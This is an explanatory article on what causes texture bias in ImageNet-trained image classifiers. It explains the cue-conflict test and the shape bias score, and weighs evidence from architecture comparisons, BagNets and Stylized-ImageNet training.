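# What causes texture bias in ImageNet-trained networks

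## What texture bias is and how it is scored

Texture bias is the tendency of an image classifier to follow an object's surface texture when its shape and texture point to different classes. An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and names the class of object in it, such as "cat" or "airplane". Given a picture of a cat with the skin of an elephant, people nearly always answer "cat", while several well-known classifiers tend to return "elephant". Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018) measured this difference in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. Their result went against a common assumption among researchers that classifiers combine edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. Researchers have since disagreed about what in the making of a classifier causes the bias, and some doubt that it is as large as the first measurements suggested.

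### Convolutional networks and ImageNet

Most of the classifiers discussed here are convolutional neural networks, or CNNs. A digital photograph is a grid of pixels, each made up of three numbers, for red, green and blue. The first layer of a CNN slides a set of filters, which are small blocks of weights a few pixels wide, over this grid. At every position, the network multiplies a filter's weights by the pixel values under them and adds up the products. The results form a map of where in the image a local pattern occurs, such as a dark-to-light edge at a certain angle. The next layer does the same to the first layer's maps, and so on, for dozens of layers in some networks. At some points the network also pools, which means it shrinks a map by keeping only the largest or the average value in each neighbourhood. The region of the image that can influence a unit, called its receptive field,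 is therefore tiny in the first layer and larger in later ones. The last layer produces one number per class, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities that add up to one.

A network's weights start out random, and training adjusts them on labelled photographs, which here come from ImageNet. The full ImageNet database held 14,197,122 images in August 2014, but "trained on ImageNet" typically refers to a smaller benchmark from a 2012 competition, according to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021). The benchmark has 1,000 classes and about 1.28 million training photographs. Its makers gathered candidate pictures from Flickr and other search engines and paid crowd workers to check them (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*). Each picture has exactly one label. No class contains another, but many are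 narrow. For example, tabby cat and Siamese cat are separate classes, as are many breeds of dog.

In each training step, the training program draws a batch of photographs and alters each one at random without changing its label, which is called data augmentation. Usually it cuts out a random rectangle, resizes it to 224 by 224 pixels and flips about half of the results left to right. The network then computes its 1,000 probabilities for each picture, and a loss function turns them into a penalty. The standard loss is the negative logarithm of the probability p that the network gave to the correct label, so the loss is about 0.1 when p = 0.9 and about 4.6 when p = 0.01. Finally, the program calculates how the loss would change with each weight and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias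 in Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained their baseline network in batches of 4,096 for 90 passes through the whole training set. The network was a ResNet-50, a 50-layer CNN widely used in this literature. It reached a top-1 accuracy of 76.6%, meaning that the label it rated most probable was correct for 76.6% of ordinary test photographs.

The loss depends only on the probability the network gives the correct label. A network that identifies a cat by its outline therefore incurs the same loss as one that identifies it by its fur, if both give "cat" the same probability. Test accuracy on ordinary photographs does not distinguish the two networks either, because the outline and the fur belong to the same animal. Distinguishing them requires images in which the shape and texture indicate different classes.

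### The cue-conflict test

Geirhos and colleagues first removed texture by showing people and networks black silhouettes and edge drawings of objects. The networks did much worse than the people. But networks tend to fail on any picture whose statistics are far from those of their training photographs, as an edge drawing's are, so the poor scores might have had little to do with texture. They therefore made images that look closer to natural ones and combine the shape of one object with the texture of another.

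They defined texture as an image region whose statistics stay the same from place to place, such as fur. Many copies of an object side by side, such as bottles, also count as texture because they form a pattern. They defined shape as the contours that describe an object's three-dimensional form, including those inside the silhouette.

They collected 160 photographs of objects on a white background, ten for each of 16 classes, and 48 photographs of textures, three per class. They kept only pictures that all four networks in the study classified correctly, so a network that fails to identify the cat in a mixed image did recognise it in the source photograph. They then merged objects and textures by style transfer, which uses a CNN already trained on ImageNet. The technique adjusts the pixels of a new image step by step until the CNN's responses to it resemble its responses to both photographs.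 The match to the object photograph is in the layout of the responses, and the match to the texture photograph is in which filters tend to respond together, regardless of where. The result is a cue-conflict image, with the shape of one thing and the texture of another. In the paper's example, a standard ResNet-50 gave the plain cat photograph a 71.1% probability of being a tabby cat. After the cat was merged with elephant skin, the network's top prediction was Indian elephant, at 63.9%.

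There were five images for each pairing of 16 shape classes with 16 texture classes, or 1,280 in total. In 80 of them the shape and texture classes are the same, such as a bicycle with bicycle texture, so only the other 1,200 count toward the score.

Five of the 16 classes are animals (cat, dog, bear, elephant and bird), five are vehicles (car, truck, bicycle, boat and airplane), and six are household objects (chair, oven, knife, bottle, clock and keyboard). The test uses so few classes because it compares networks with people, and most people cannot name a hundred breeds of dog, as Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues point out in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021). Geirhos and others chose the list earlier, in *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017), using WordNet, a database of English words that records which things are kinds of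 which (a German shepherd is a kind of dog). They kept 16 unambiguous everyday classes with enough pictures in each, which together cover 227 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

A network still produces 1,000 probabilities, so the experimenter ignores the outputs for 773 classes and combines the other 227 into 16 broad classes. The 2017 work chose the broad class containing the most probable of the 227. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018) added up the probabilities within each broad class and took the largest sum, as did Hermann and colleagues. The 2021 paper by Geirhos and colleagues uses the average instead, which is the right choice if all 16 classes are equally likely beforehand. The choice of rule can change the answer. Suppose a network gives 0.2% to each of 100 dog breeds and 10% to a broad class that consists of one ImageNet class. Dog wins by 20% to 10% if the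 probabilities are summed, but loses by 0.2% to 10% if they are averaged. Small differences between scores from different papers therefore deserve some caution.

Ten people took the cue-conflict test. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds and a patch of visual noise followed it, to limit feedback processing in the visual system and so make the comparison with a network that works in a single pass fairer. The person then had a second and a half to click on one of 16 icons. The instructions were neutral and told participants that there was no right or wrong answer. Of the human answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% matched the shape. For the four networks the figures were:

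| Classifier | Answers by shape | Answers by texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

Geirhos and colleagues checked the human result by asking ten other people to ignore the shapes and click on the texture. These participants still leaned substantially towards shape. Hermann and colleagues later calculated from the same data that the participants named the texture correctly only 14.2% of the time, compared with 6.25% for guessing, so part of the difficulty may lie in the images. In another control, Geirhos and colleagues cut textures into the shapes of objects instead of using style transfer. People again went by shape, and the networks still had a texture bias, but it was weaker.

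### The shape bias score

The middle column of the table is what the literature calls shape bias. It rests on two simpler quantities. Shape match is the percentage of all cue-conflict images that a model assigns to the shape's class, and texture match is the percentage that it assigns to the texture's class. Then

shape bias = shape match / (shape match + texture match)

and a model with a score below 50% has a texture bias. The baseline ResNet-50 of Hermann and colleagues had a shape match of 11.7% and a texture match of 48.4%, which gives 11.7 / (11.7 + 48.4) = 11.7 / 60.1 = 19.5%.

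Of the 1,200 images, the network assigned about 140 to the class of the shape and about 580 to the class of the texture. It assigned the other 480 or so (40%) to one of the 14 classes that were in neither source picture. The formula excludes these images, such as a cat with elephant skin that the network classifies as a bear. People also made such errors, and Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a substantial fraction of the images seemed hard for both people and networks.

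The score is a ratio, so it doesn't show how often a model recognises either cue. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, describe the test as still the de facto standard. They give the example of a model that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right, which has a shape bias of 80%, the same as a model that gets 80% of shapes and 20% of textures right. A program that picks one of the 16 classes at random would match the shape and the texture 6.25% of the time each. Its shape bias would be 50%, higher than that of any of the four networks in the original study.

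A score can therefore rise, and sometimes does, because texture match falls while shape match stays the same. Hermann and colleagues compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with one first trained to identify how many quarter turns a picture had been rotated. For the second network, they trained only a new final layer on ImageNet labels.

| ResNet-50 | Shape match | Texture match | Neither | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
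| Trained on labels | 13.5% | 48.2% | 38.3% | 21.9% |
| Trained on rotations first | 14.2% | 29.8% | 56.0% | 32.3% |

The score is ten points higher in the second row, but shape match barely rose. Had it stayed at 13.5%, the fall in texture match alone would have raised the score to 31.2%. The images that the network no longer assigned to the texture's class went almost entirely to classes that matched neither cue. Shape match is therefore the first thing to check before taking a rise in shape bias to mean that the network uses shape more. It is also disputed whether the images separate the two cues properly. Burgert and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that the texture component also carries colour and pieces of contour.

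### Why a cause is hard to isolate

Showing that architecture causes texture bias requires two networks that differ only in architecture, and the same applies to any other possible cause. Such pairs are rare among published models, which tend to differ in architecture, data, augmentation and objective at once.

Among the four networks in the original study, AlexNet scored 42.9% and ResNet-50 scored 22.1%, but the two came from different software libraries. Hermann and colleagues report that Geirhos and colleagues later tested an AlexNet from the same library as the ResNet-50, trained with the usual random crops, and it scored 25.3%. That reduced the gap from about 21 points to about 3. Most of the original gap apparently came from how the first AlexNet was produced rather than from its architecture.

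Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, criticise earlier studies for letting architecture vary along with everything else. They compared 48 ResNet-50 models, all trained on ImageNet without outside data, that differ only in how they were trained. Two models from newer training recipes scored 13% and 17%, below the standard version's 22.1%, so the recipe can change the score even when the architecture and images stay the same. However, a recipe changes several things at once, and this comparison does not show which of them caused the difference.

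CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with the text that accompanies them on the web, shows how hard it can be to separate the effects of data, objective and architecture. It learned from 400 million images with a joint image-and-text objective, and its best-known versions use a vision transformer, which relates patches of an image to one another, whereas a CNN slides filters over the image. To find out why CLIP handles distorted images so well, Geirhos and colleagues (2021) changed a ResNet-50 to match CLIP in one respect at a time. Neither labels from CLIP nor CLIP's objective helped, and they found that objective and architecture interact. The experiment concerned robustness, not texture bias, but if the causes of texture bias interact in the same way, there may be no single correct way to say how much each contributes.

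Changing one factor alone also causes a problem, because accuracy usually changes with it. The rotation-trained network above reached only 44.4% top-1 accuracy on ImageNet, against 75.8% for its counterpart, and a weaker classifier may well match fewer textures because it recognises less overall.

There are five current views of the cause. Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, attributes it to the architecture, because small receptive fields favour local detail and pooling discards the spatial relations that make up a global shape. Geirhos and colleagues blamed the dataset, because local textures are enough to get most ImageNet labels right. They found that the same ResNet-50 scored 81% after training on a version of ImageNet with the textures of random paintings. Hermann and colleagues found that the largest effects came from how augmentation crops and alters the training photographs.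 Another possible cause is the objective, since a network that only has to tell 1,000 labelled classes apart needs only the features that help separate them. Burgert and colleagues argue that the standard test overstates the bias and that CNNs rely mainly on local shape.

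## The case that the network's architecture is the cause

If the architecture is the cause, a CNN relies on texture because of how it computes, and would do so whatever photographs it was trained on. Baker, Garrigan and colleagues (2023), in *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, begin with convolution, which they describe as local and literal. It is local because each output depends on a small neighbourhood, and literal because it depends on the values there. A square made of green dots and one made of short black lines have few pixel values in common, but both are squares because of how their parts are arranged.

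Pooling discards some information about how features are arranged. Max pooling, for example, keeps only the largest response in each neighbourhood, so the pooled output of a filter that detects cat ears is the same wherever in the neighbourhood the ear is. This helps the network recognise a cat that has moved slightly, but the next layer no longer receives the exact distance between the ears.

The end of a ResNet-50 shows how far this could go. For a 224-pixel image, the last convolutional layer produces 2,048 maps, each a grid of 7 by 7 values. The network averages the 49 values in each map, and its final layer scores a class by taking a weighted sum of the 2,048 averages. Write a_k(p) for the value of map k at position p, and w_k for the weight between map k and the class "tabby cat". Leaving out a constant, the score for "tabby cat" is

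Σ_k w_k × (1/49) Σ_p a_k(p) = (1/49) Σ_p [ Σ_k w_k × a_k(p) ]

The network's score for "tabby cat" is the average of 49 scores, one from each position in the final feature map, so shuffling the positions would not change it. A patch of fur raises the average wherever it is, and a photograph of a cat has many patches of fur but only one outline. A network could therefore classify the photograph correctly by adding up local evidence, without representing the outline.

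The argument's weak point is that each of the 49 votes can draw on much more than a forty-ninth of the picture. In the last layers of a ResNet-50, the receptive field is larger than the whole input, so a single vote could in principle depend on a complete outline. *Computer Vision and Its Relationship to Cognitive Science* (2026) describes the units of CNNs as capturing only local context, which overstates the limit for a network this deep. Baker and colleagues concede that CNNs can in theory capture an enormous number of spatial relations, but they question whether a CNN can learn a relation apart from the particular pixels that display it.

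The description fits BagNets, which resemble a ResNet but have receptive fields of at most 9, 17 or 33 pixels. They still classify ImageNet photographs fairly well. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) tested them on pairs of pictures made from the same 16 square pieces, arranged to form, for example, a wolf in one picture and an elephant in the other. A model scores only if it names both pictures correctly, which random guessing would do for about 1.2% of pairs. The three BagNets scored between 1.4% and 5.5%, an ordinary ResNet-50 did only somewhat better at 16.7%, and some of the best models scored 77.8%. Very small receptive fields evidently prevent a network from using the arrangement of parts.

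### Outlines, silhouettes and scrambled parts

Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) ran the experiments most often cited for this view, reported in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*. They tested two CNNs trained on ImageNet, the eight-layer AlexNet and the 19-layer VGG-19.

The first experiment tested VGG-19 on silhouettes of 40 objects, each filled with the surface of something else, such as a teapot with the surface of a golf ball. The network's first choice matched the shape in five images, the texture in four, and neither in the other 31. By the usual formula that is a shape bias of 56%, but nine images are too few for a reliable estimate. The network gave the shape's class a higher probability than the texture's class for 14 of the 20 manufactured objects, but for only 3 of the 20 animals.

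Next they tested the network on pictures of objects without their usual surfaces. For these pictures, they counted an answer as correct if the right class was among the network's five most probable.

| Pictures | VGG-19 | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|
| 20 glass figurines | 2 | 0 |
| 40 outline drawings | 2 | 1 |
| 40 black silhouettes | 20 | 15 |

People recognise such pictures easily. Getting half of the silhouettes right requires some information about shape, and Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck had already found in *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity* (2016) that networks trained on natural photographs become sensitive to shape. Baker and colleagues proposed from the errors that the networks use short stretches of contour but not the way these fit together. For example, VGG-19 classified a bear whose outline consisted mostly of straight lines as a warplane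 or a stretcher. A warplane also has straight edges, but its overall shape is very different from a bear's.

To test this, they took six silhouettes that VGG-19 had classified correctly and altered each in two ways. First, they moved the parts around, which keeps most of the local contour but destroys the overall shape. The correct class was still among the network's top five guesses for five of the six, whereas people who saw the pictures for one second named only 28% correctly. Second, they kept the overall shape but made the edges jagged. The network got none of the six right, while people named 92% correctly.

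This striking reversal comes from only six pictures and one network. The jagged edges may also have introduced a misleading texture, since the network's guesses included poodles and curly-coated retrievers. More importantly, both networks had the usual ImageNet training, so the experiment cannot show whether CNNs are unable to learn global shape or just didn't learn it from ImageNet. Baker and colleagues acknowledge this. They suspected that CNNs would fail to classify by global shape even after being trained to do so, but left the question to future experiments.

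This finding also does not fully explain texture bias. In the cue-conflict test, a network that recognises a cat by the contour of one ear is counted as using shape. If CNNs can use local contours, as these experiments suggest, then being unable to combine them into a whole does not explain why they rely on fur rather than ears. Local computation better explains why networks make little use of the arrangement of parts than why they score 20% on the cue-conflict test.

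### Whether a convolutional network can learn arrangement

In 2023, Baker and colleagues trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on tasks that depend on a relation. In one, the network had to decide whether a dot was inside or outside a closed figure. Even when training could change every weight, accuracy reached only 74%, and it fell to about 66% on new kinds of figure. In another, the network had to decide whether the polygon containing a dot had more sides than the polygon beside it. The networks learned this for polygons with three to five sides but performed at chance with six to ten. People learned each rule from a few examples and easily applied it to new figures. This is the best evidence for a limit in the architecture, but it doesn't show that the limit causes texture bias, because a network can use a cat's outline without an abstract concept of "more sides".

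Evidence closer to object recognition is more favourable to CNNs. In *Does Resistance to Style-Transfer Equal Global Shape Bias?*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2023) showed networks a photograph together with two synthetic versions that had the same local patterns in a different layout. The network had to pick the odd one out by comparing its internal responses to the three pictures. People were right 85.5% of the time and a standard ResNet-50 69.4%, where chance is 33.3%. Wen and colleagues then trained a ResNet-50 with the scrambled pictures as 1,000 additional classes, so that it had to tell a scrambled cat from an intact one. It scored 98.6%, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary photographs. The network may partly have learned to detect traces of the program that made the scrambled pictures. Still, the same layers that had been largely insensitive to layout became very sensitive to it once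 the training labels depended on it.

Doshi (2025) likewise found that purely feedforward networks, in which signals pass from input to output without loops, can learn to join separate line segments into a contour after additional training on contour detection. Changing the architecture alone has been less successful. According to AZoLifeSciences' *DCNNs are insensitive to object configuration* (2022), Nicholas Baker and James Elder found that modifications meant to make networks more brain-like did not make them sensitive to how parts fit together. Elder speculated that networks would need to learn a broader range of tasks than naming categories.

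Another way to look for a limit is to find where the network loses shape information. Hermann and colleagues froze ImageNet-trained networks and trained a linear classifier to identify the shape or texture of cue-conflict images from the networks' internal responses. The classifier identified 66.2% of shapes and 80.9% of textures from ResNet-50's responses just before the final averaging, compared with 6.25% expected from guessing. It identified fewer shapes after the averaging, as the pooling argument predicts, but it also had only 1/49 as many input values. It identified shape more accurately than texture from AlexNet's convolutional layers, by 77.9% to 65.6%.

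AlexNet has no final averaging step. Its last convolutional maps go into fully connected layers, which have a separate weight for every position and so could preserve the whole spatial layout. Shape still became harder to decode in those layers. Their structure doesn't force them to discard position, so the learned weights are the more likely cause.

### Replacing parts of the architecture

A direct test is to change the architecture and retrain on the same photographs. Hermann and colleagues did this with convolution itself. They compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with a version that replaces every convolutional layer with local attention. Instead of using fixed weights, attention works out from the content of the image how much each neighbouring position should count. Both networks trained with the same settings. They also measured the shape bias of several other designs:

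| Network | Shape bias | Shape match | Texture match |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, local attention | 20.2% | 12.8% | 50.7% |
| ResNet-50, convolution, same settings | 23.2% | 14.4% | 47.7% |
| AlexNet | 28.2% | 16.4% | 41.8% |
| VGG16 | 11.2% | 7.6% | 60.1% |
| ResNet-50, baseline | 19.5% | 11.7% | 48.4% |
| CORnet-Z | 14.9% | 9.2% | 52.2% |
| CORnet-R | 36.7% | 19.6% | 33.8% |
| CORnet-S | 20.3% | 13.3% | 51.9% |

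Removing convolution lowered the score by three points, whereas it should have raised the score if convolution causes the bias. The drop is also smaller than the 3.7-point difference between the table's two convolutional ResNet-50s, which came from different training setups. The experiment is evidence against convolution as the cause, but it doesn't settle whether local processing in general is the cause, because each attention layer covered only a 7 by 7 neighbourhood.

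AlexNet and VGG16 make a more informative pair, because Hermann and colleagues trained both with the same settings. AlexNet's shape bias was 17 points higher. It matched the shape more than twice as often as VGG16, so its higher score is not just due to recognising fewer textures. The pooling argument does not predict this gap, since both networks end in fully connected layers. ResNet-50, which averages over positions at the end, scored between them.

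AlexNet also had the higher score when Hermann and colleagues compared it with a ResNet-50 under three training objectives. The gap was about 8 points for networks trained on labels and about 15 for the other two objectives. In all three comparisons, AlexNet had the higher shape match and the lower texture match. Architecture therefore has its own effect, which does not seem to come from depth or general quality, since AlexNet is the oldest and least accurate of these networks.

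The CORnets are CNNs modelled on the part of the primate visual system that recognises objects. If texture bias came from being unlike a brain, they should have less of it. CORnet-S, which matches brain and behavioural measurements best, scores about the same as a ResNet-50. CORnet-R scores much higher, and its shape match is double that of CORnet-Z. Both CORnet-R and CORnet-S have recurrent connections, which feed a layer's output back into the network, so recurrence alone probably does not explain CORnet-R's higher score. Hermann and colleagues also used the published versions of these models rather than training them under common conditions, so the 22 points between CORnet-Z and CORnet-R may not all come from architecture.

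Finally, they compared 16 accurate ImageNet models trained with the same hyperparameters, such as the size of each weight adjustment. Models with higher accuracy had higher shape bias and shape match, while texture match had no significant relation to accuracy. The better architectures thus seem to extract more shape information without losing texture information, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the two cues compete for a fixed capacity. Still, every architecture in the study followed texture more often than shape when trained on ImageNet in the standard way.

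### Sparse activation and dilated pooling

Some changes to a network's internal operations are supposed to raise shape bias without changing the photographs. Li, Li and colleagues (2023) based one such change, described in *Emergence of Shape Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks through Activation Sparsity*, on the visual cortex, where only a few neurons respond strongly to any one image. Their method keeps the strongest responses in each feature map and sets the rest to zero. Keeping 20% of a 28-by-28 map, for example, leaves about 157 of its 784 values.

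Li and colleagues tested the idea that distinctive parts of an object produce a few strong responses, while texture produces many weak ones. They generated images to match the responses of VGG16. When they left out the strongest responses, the images lost most of their structure and looked like plain texture.

They measured shape bias in two ways. The first was the standard cue-conflict score. They added the operation to already trained AlexNet and VGG16 networks, and when it kept 10% or 20% of responses, the score rose to match or exceed that of the best vision transformers. The training images and weights stayed the same, so only the added operation can explain the rise. However, they report the score only as a ratio, and their own account of what the weak responses contain suggests that it may have risen just because texture information was lost.

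For the second measure, they trained ResNet-18 networks on two sets of ten ImageNet classes and tested them on photographs repainted in unrelated styles. Adding the operation raised accuracy on these pictures from 49.3% to 55.4% on one set and from 52.4% to 59.7% on the other, and slightly raised accuracy on ordinary photographs. The gain on the repainted pictures shows that the operation helps the networks classify objects whose usual texture is missing. These accuracies are not shape bias scores, because the repainted pictures contain no second class for the network to choose. In the anagram test, Doshi and colleagues found that sparser networks had a higher shape bias but were no better at recognising objects from the arrangement of their parts.

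Dilated max-pooling has weaker support. A max-pooling layer normally takes the largest of the nine values in a 3 by 3 block. With a dilation of 2, it skips every other position, so the nine values span a 5 by 5 block and each unit draws on a wider area. Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026), in *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, made this change in a trained ResNeXt-50, a close relative of ResNet-50. They froze the convolutional weights and trained only a new final layer on each of six small datasets.

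| Dataset | Standard pooling | Dilated pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Sketches | 54.5% | 53.6% |
| Silhouettes | 92.9% | 93.4% |
| Anime faces | 70.8% | 69.2% |
| Traffic signs | 84.7% | 86.4% |
| Textures | 46.6% | 42.9% |
| Dog breeds | 71.5% | 58.7% |

Sawada and colleagues interpret these accuracies as a shift toward shape, but they did not report a cue-conflict score. The network lost 12.8 points on dog breeds, gained at most 1.7 points anywhere, and got slightly worse on sketches, where shape matters most. These results look more like damage to texture recognition than better use of shape. Some of the damage may have occurred because the frozen layers had learned to work with undilated maps.

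The same paper reports a better result for dilated convolution, which spreads out the filters themselves. The network was trained on ImageNet with the dilation already in place. It scored 3.1 points higher than the standard network on sketches and 2.1 points higher on silhouettes, but 26.5 points lower on dog breeds. Wider receptive fields may therefore help a little with shape but greatly reduce accuracy on classes that differ mainly in fine detail.

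### How much of the bias architecture explains

Vision transformers can relate distant patches of an image directly, and they often score higher than CNNs on the cue-conflict test, but the published models usually differ in training as well. The local-attention ResNet-50 had matched training and showed no benefit, though it could not relate distant patches. When the architecture is held fixed, a transformer's scores depend heavily on its training, so being able to relate distant patches does not ensure that a network learns to do so. Doshi and colleagues tested two ViT-B/16 models with nearly the same ImageNet accuracy. The one trained on labels scored 23.6% on the anagrams, and the one trained to match images with text scored 77.8%. In the odd-one-out test of Wen and colleagues, a ViT-B trained on labels scored 54.8%, below the ResNet-50, while a ViT-B trained to fill in hidden parts of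 images scored 93.7%.

Among standard networks trained on ImageNet with matched settings, architecture accounts for differences of up to about 17 points in shape scores, but all the scores are well below 50%. Most of the gap to human scores remains with any of these architectures. A network with convolution and pooling can still score high, since the ResNet-50 that Geirhos and colleagues trained on painted textures scored 81%. These comparisons cannot exclude a contribution from something all the networks share, such as building up from small neighbourhoods, which may make texture easier to use than shape when the training data allow either. Architecture would then be a contributing condition, but whether the bias appears would still depend on the training.

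## The case that ImageNet's images and labels are the cause

Training on repainted photographs raised a ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%, which suggests that the data is the main cause. On this view, a network learns whatever predicts the label, and texture predicts ImageNet labels so well that a network can reach a low loss with little use of shape. Objects in photographs nearly always have their usual surfaces, such as fur on cats. The labels may add to the effect, because many of the 1,000 classes, especially the dog breeds, have similar shapes and differ mainly in surface detail.

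### How well small patches predict the label

BagNets, the networks with tiny receptive fields that did so badly on the anagram test, provide the main evidence that local detail nearly suffices. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, designed them to classify photographs without using the arrangement of parts. A BagNet works in four steps:

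1. It takes small square patches from all over the photograph, each 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide, and computes 2,048 numbers to describe each patch.
2. A linear classifier turns these numbers into 1,000 scores for that patch alone, one per class.
3. The network averages each class's scores over all the patches.
4. The softmax function turns the 1,000 averages into probabilities.

In an ordinary ResNet-50, each of the averaged scores can depend on the whole image. To prevent this, Brendel and Bethge built BagNets by replacing most of the 3 by 3 filters with 1 by 1 filters, which cannot bring in information from neighbouring positions. A BagNet averages the scores of separate patches, so a patch's position has no effect on the result. For example, five separate wheels would give a BagNet more evidence for "bicycle" than a photograph of a complete bicycle.

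With 17-pixel patches, each covering about 0.6% of the image, the network's five most probable classes included the correct one for 80.5% of test photographs, about as good as AlexNet. With 33-pixel patches, the figure was 87.6%. Before deep networks, the best methods that counted local features reached about 75%.

But local detail includes more than texture. When Brendel and Bethge mapped which parts of the images BagNets relied on, much of the evidence lay along the edges of objects, and in animals the eyes and legs were important. The networks identified flamingos by their beaks. They often identified the tench, a large fish, by human fingers against a greenish background, because people tend to hold the fish up for the camera. A beak is a small shape, and the fingers are not part of the fish. The accuracy of BagNets therefore shows that classifying ImageNet images rarely requires global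 shape, but not that texture alone is enough.

VGG-16, an ordinary network, seems to classify images by adding up local evidence even though nothing forces it to. When Brendel and Bethge scrambled photographs in a way that kept local patterns but moved them around, VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%. They also masked patches of a photograph, first one at a time and then all at once. If a network just adds up local evidence, the effect of masking all the patches together should equal the sum of the separate effects. This was roughly true of VGG-16 for patches more than 30 pixels apart. Deeper networks departed further from simple addition, so they combine distant parts to some extent. Yet ResNet-50's shape bias is only five to eight points higher than VGG-16's, which suggests that combining distant parts does not by itself make a network follow shape.

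### What happens when texture stops predicting the label

Geirhos and colleagues tested the dataset explanation by making texture useless for predicting the label. They repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434, and kept the original label. This usually preserves an object's main outlines but replaces its texture with brushwork unrelated to its class. They trained BagNets and an ordinary ResNet-50 on the resulting dataset, Stylized-ImageNet. The table gives the percentage of test images whose correct class was among the network's top five predictions.

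| Network | Trained and tested on photographs | Trained and tested on repainted photographs |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | 70.0% | 10.0% |
| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 92.9% | 79.0% |

Repainting the images lowered accuracy by about 14 points for the ResNet-50 and by 60 points for the most restricted BagNet. It evidently removed most of the useful information in small patches, but a network that could use larger regions still did fairly well.

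The strongest single result in favour of the dataset view is the 81% shape bias of the ResNet-50 in the last column. Its architecture, labels and underlying photographs were the same as in ordinary training, so the change in the images' surface textures must have produced the higher score. Geirhos and colleagues repainted the training images with a different style-transfer method from the one behind the cue-conflict images, so the network is unlikely to have scored well just because it had learned to ignore one program's artefacts.

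Shape is also nearly sufficient for classifying ImageNet photographs, so the sufficiency of texture does not establish why networks normally follow it. The network trained only on repainted pictures got 82.6% of ordinary ImageNet photographs right by the same top-five measure, slightly better than the BagNet with 17-pixel patches. (The network trained on photographs got only 16.4% of repainted pictures right.) If either large-scale shape or small patches can get a network past 80%, something more has to explain why it follows texture when the two conflict. Texture may be the slightly better predictor or the easier one to learn, or the random crops used in training may cut away too much of the shape.

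Networks do not always learn whatever best predicts the label. Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, trained networks on images in which fine pattern matters more than outline, such as tissue samples, fabrics and ground surfaces. They split the images into components, ranging from gradual changes such as shading to fine detail, and measured how much accuracy fell when they removed each component from the test images. The networks relied mostly on a few of the most gradual components. But when the researchers removed those components from both the training and the test images, accuracy rose by up to 10%, so the networks had been relying on a weaker cue while a stronger one was available. Gradual components are not the same as shape, and these datasets were much smaller than ImageNet, so the result may not carry over.

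Training data also strongly influences which mistakes a network makes. Geirhos and colleagues (2021) measured error consistency, the extent to which two networks are right and wrong on the same images beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. A value of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Pair of networks | Cue-conflict images | Edge drawings | Silhouettes |
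|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 and VGG-16, both trained on ImageNet | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer, both trained on ImageNet | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.68 |
| ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and ResNet-50 trained on repainted images | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.67 |

On cue-conflict images and edge drawings, networks with different architectures trained on the same images agreed more than networks with the same architecture trained on different images. On silhouettes there was little difference. But repainting every image changes a dataset drastically, and networks trained on two ordinary collections of photographs would probably be more similar.

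### Which textures go with which classes

If networks pick up textures from ImageNet, it should be possible to find out which textures they connect with which objects. Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel (2024), in *Err on the Side of Texture*, used 362,880 synthetic pictures of 56 kinds of texture, such as "hairy", "grid" and "waffled". They ran them through a ResNet-50 and seven other networks trained on ImageNet, and counted how often each texture led to each of the 1,000 classes. From the counts they calculated a texture association value for every pair of a texture i and a class j:

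TAV = P(j | i) × (1 − H_i) × P(i | j) × (1 − H_j)

Here P(j | i) is the share of pictures of texture i that the network assigns to class j, and P(i | j) is the share of pictures assigned to class j that have texture i. The entropy H_i is larger when a texture's pictures are spread over many classes, and the entropy H_j is larger when a class receives pictures of many textures. The value is therefore high when the network usually assigns a texture to one class and assigns few other textures to that class.

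Many of the strongest pairs are unsurprising, such as waffled textures with waffle irons and grids with window screens. Another is paisley with aprons. Aprons don't have to be paisley, so the network probably learned this connection from the particular aprons in ImageNet. The ResNet-50 also gave its first choice a probability above 96% for more than 25,000 of the pictures, or about 7%, even though they showed textures rather than objects.

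Hoak and colleagues then asked whether these associations matter for ordinary photographs. To find out, they first inferred each photograph's texture from the network's own output. For each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs, they compared the network's 1,000 class probabilities with each texture's 1,000 association values and picked the closest match. To check the method, they asked ten graduate students to choose the best of four textures for a sample of photographs. The students agreed with the method 61% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Agreement was above 90% for "hairy" and "fluffy" but only 13% for "cobwebbed".

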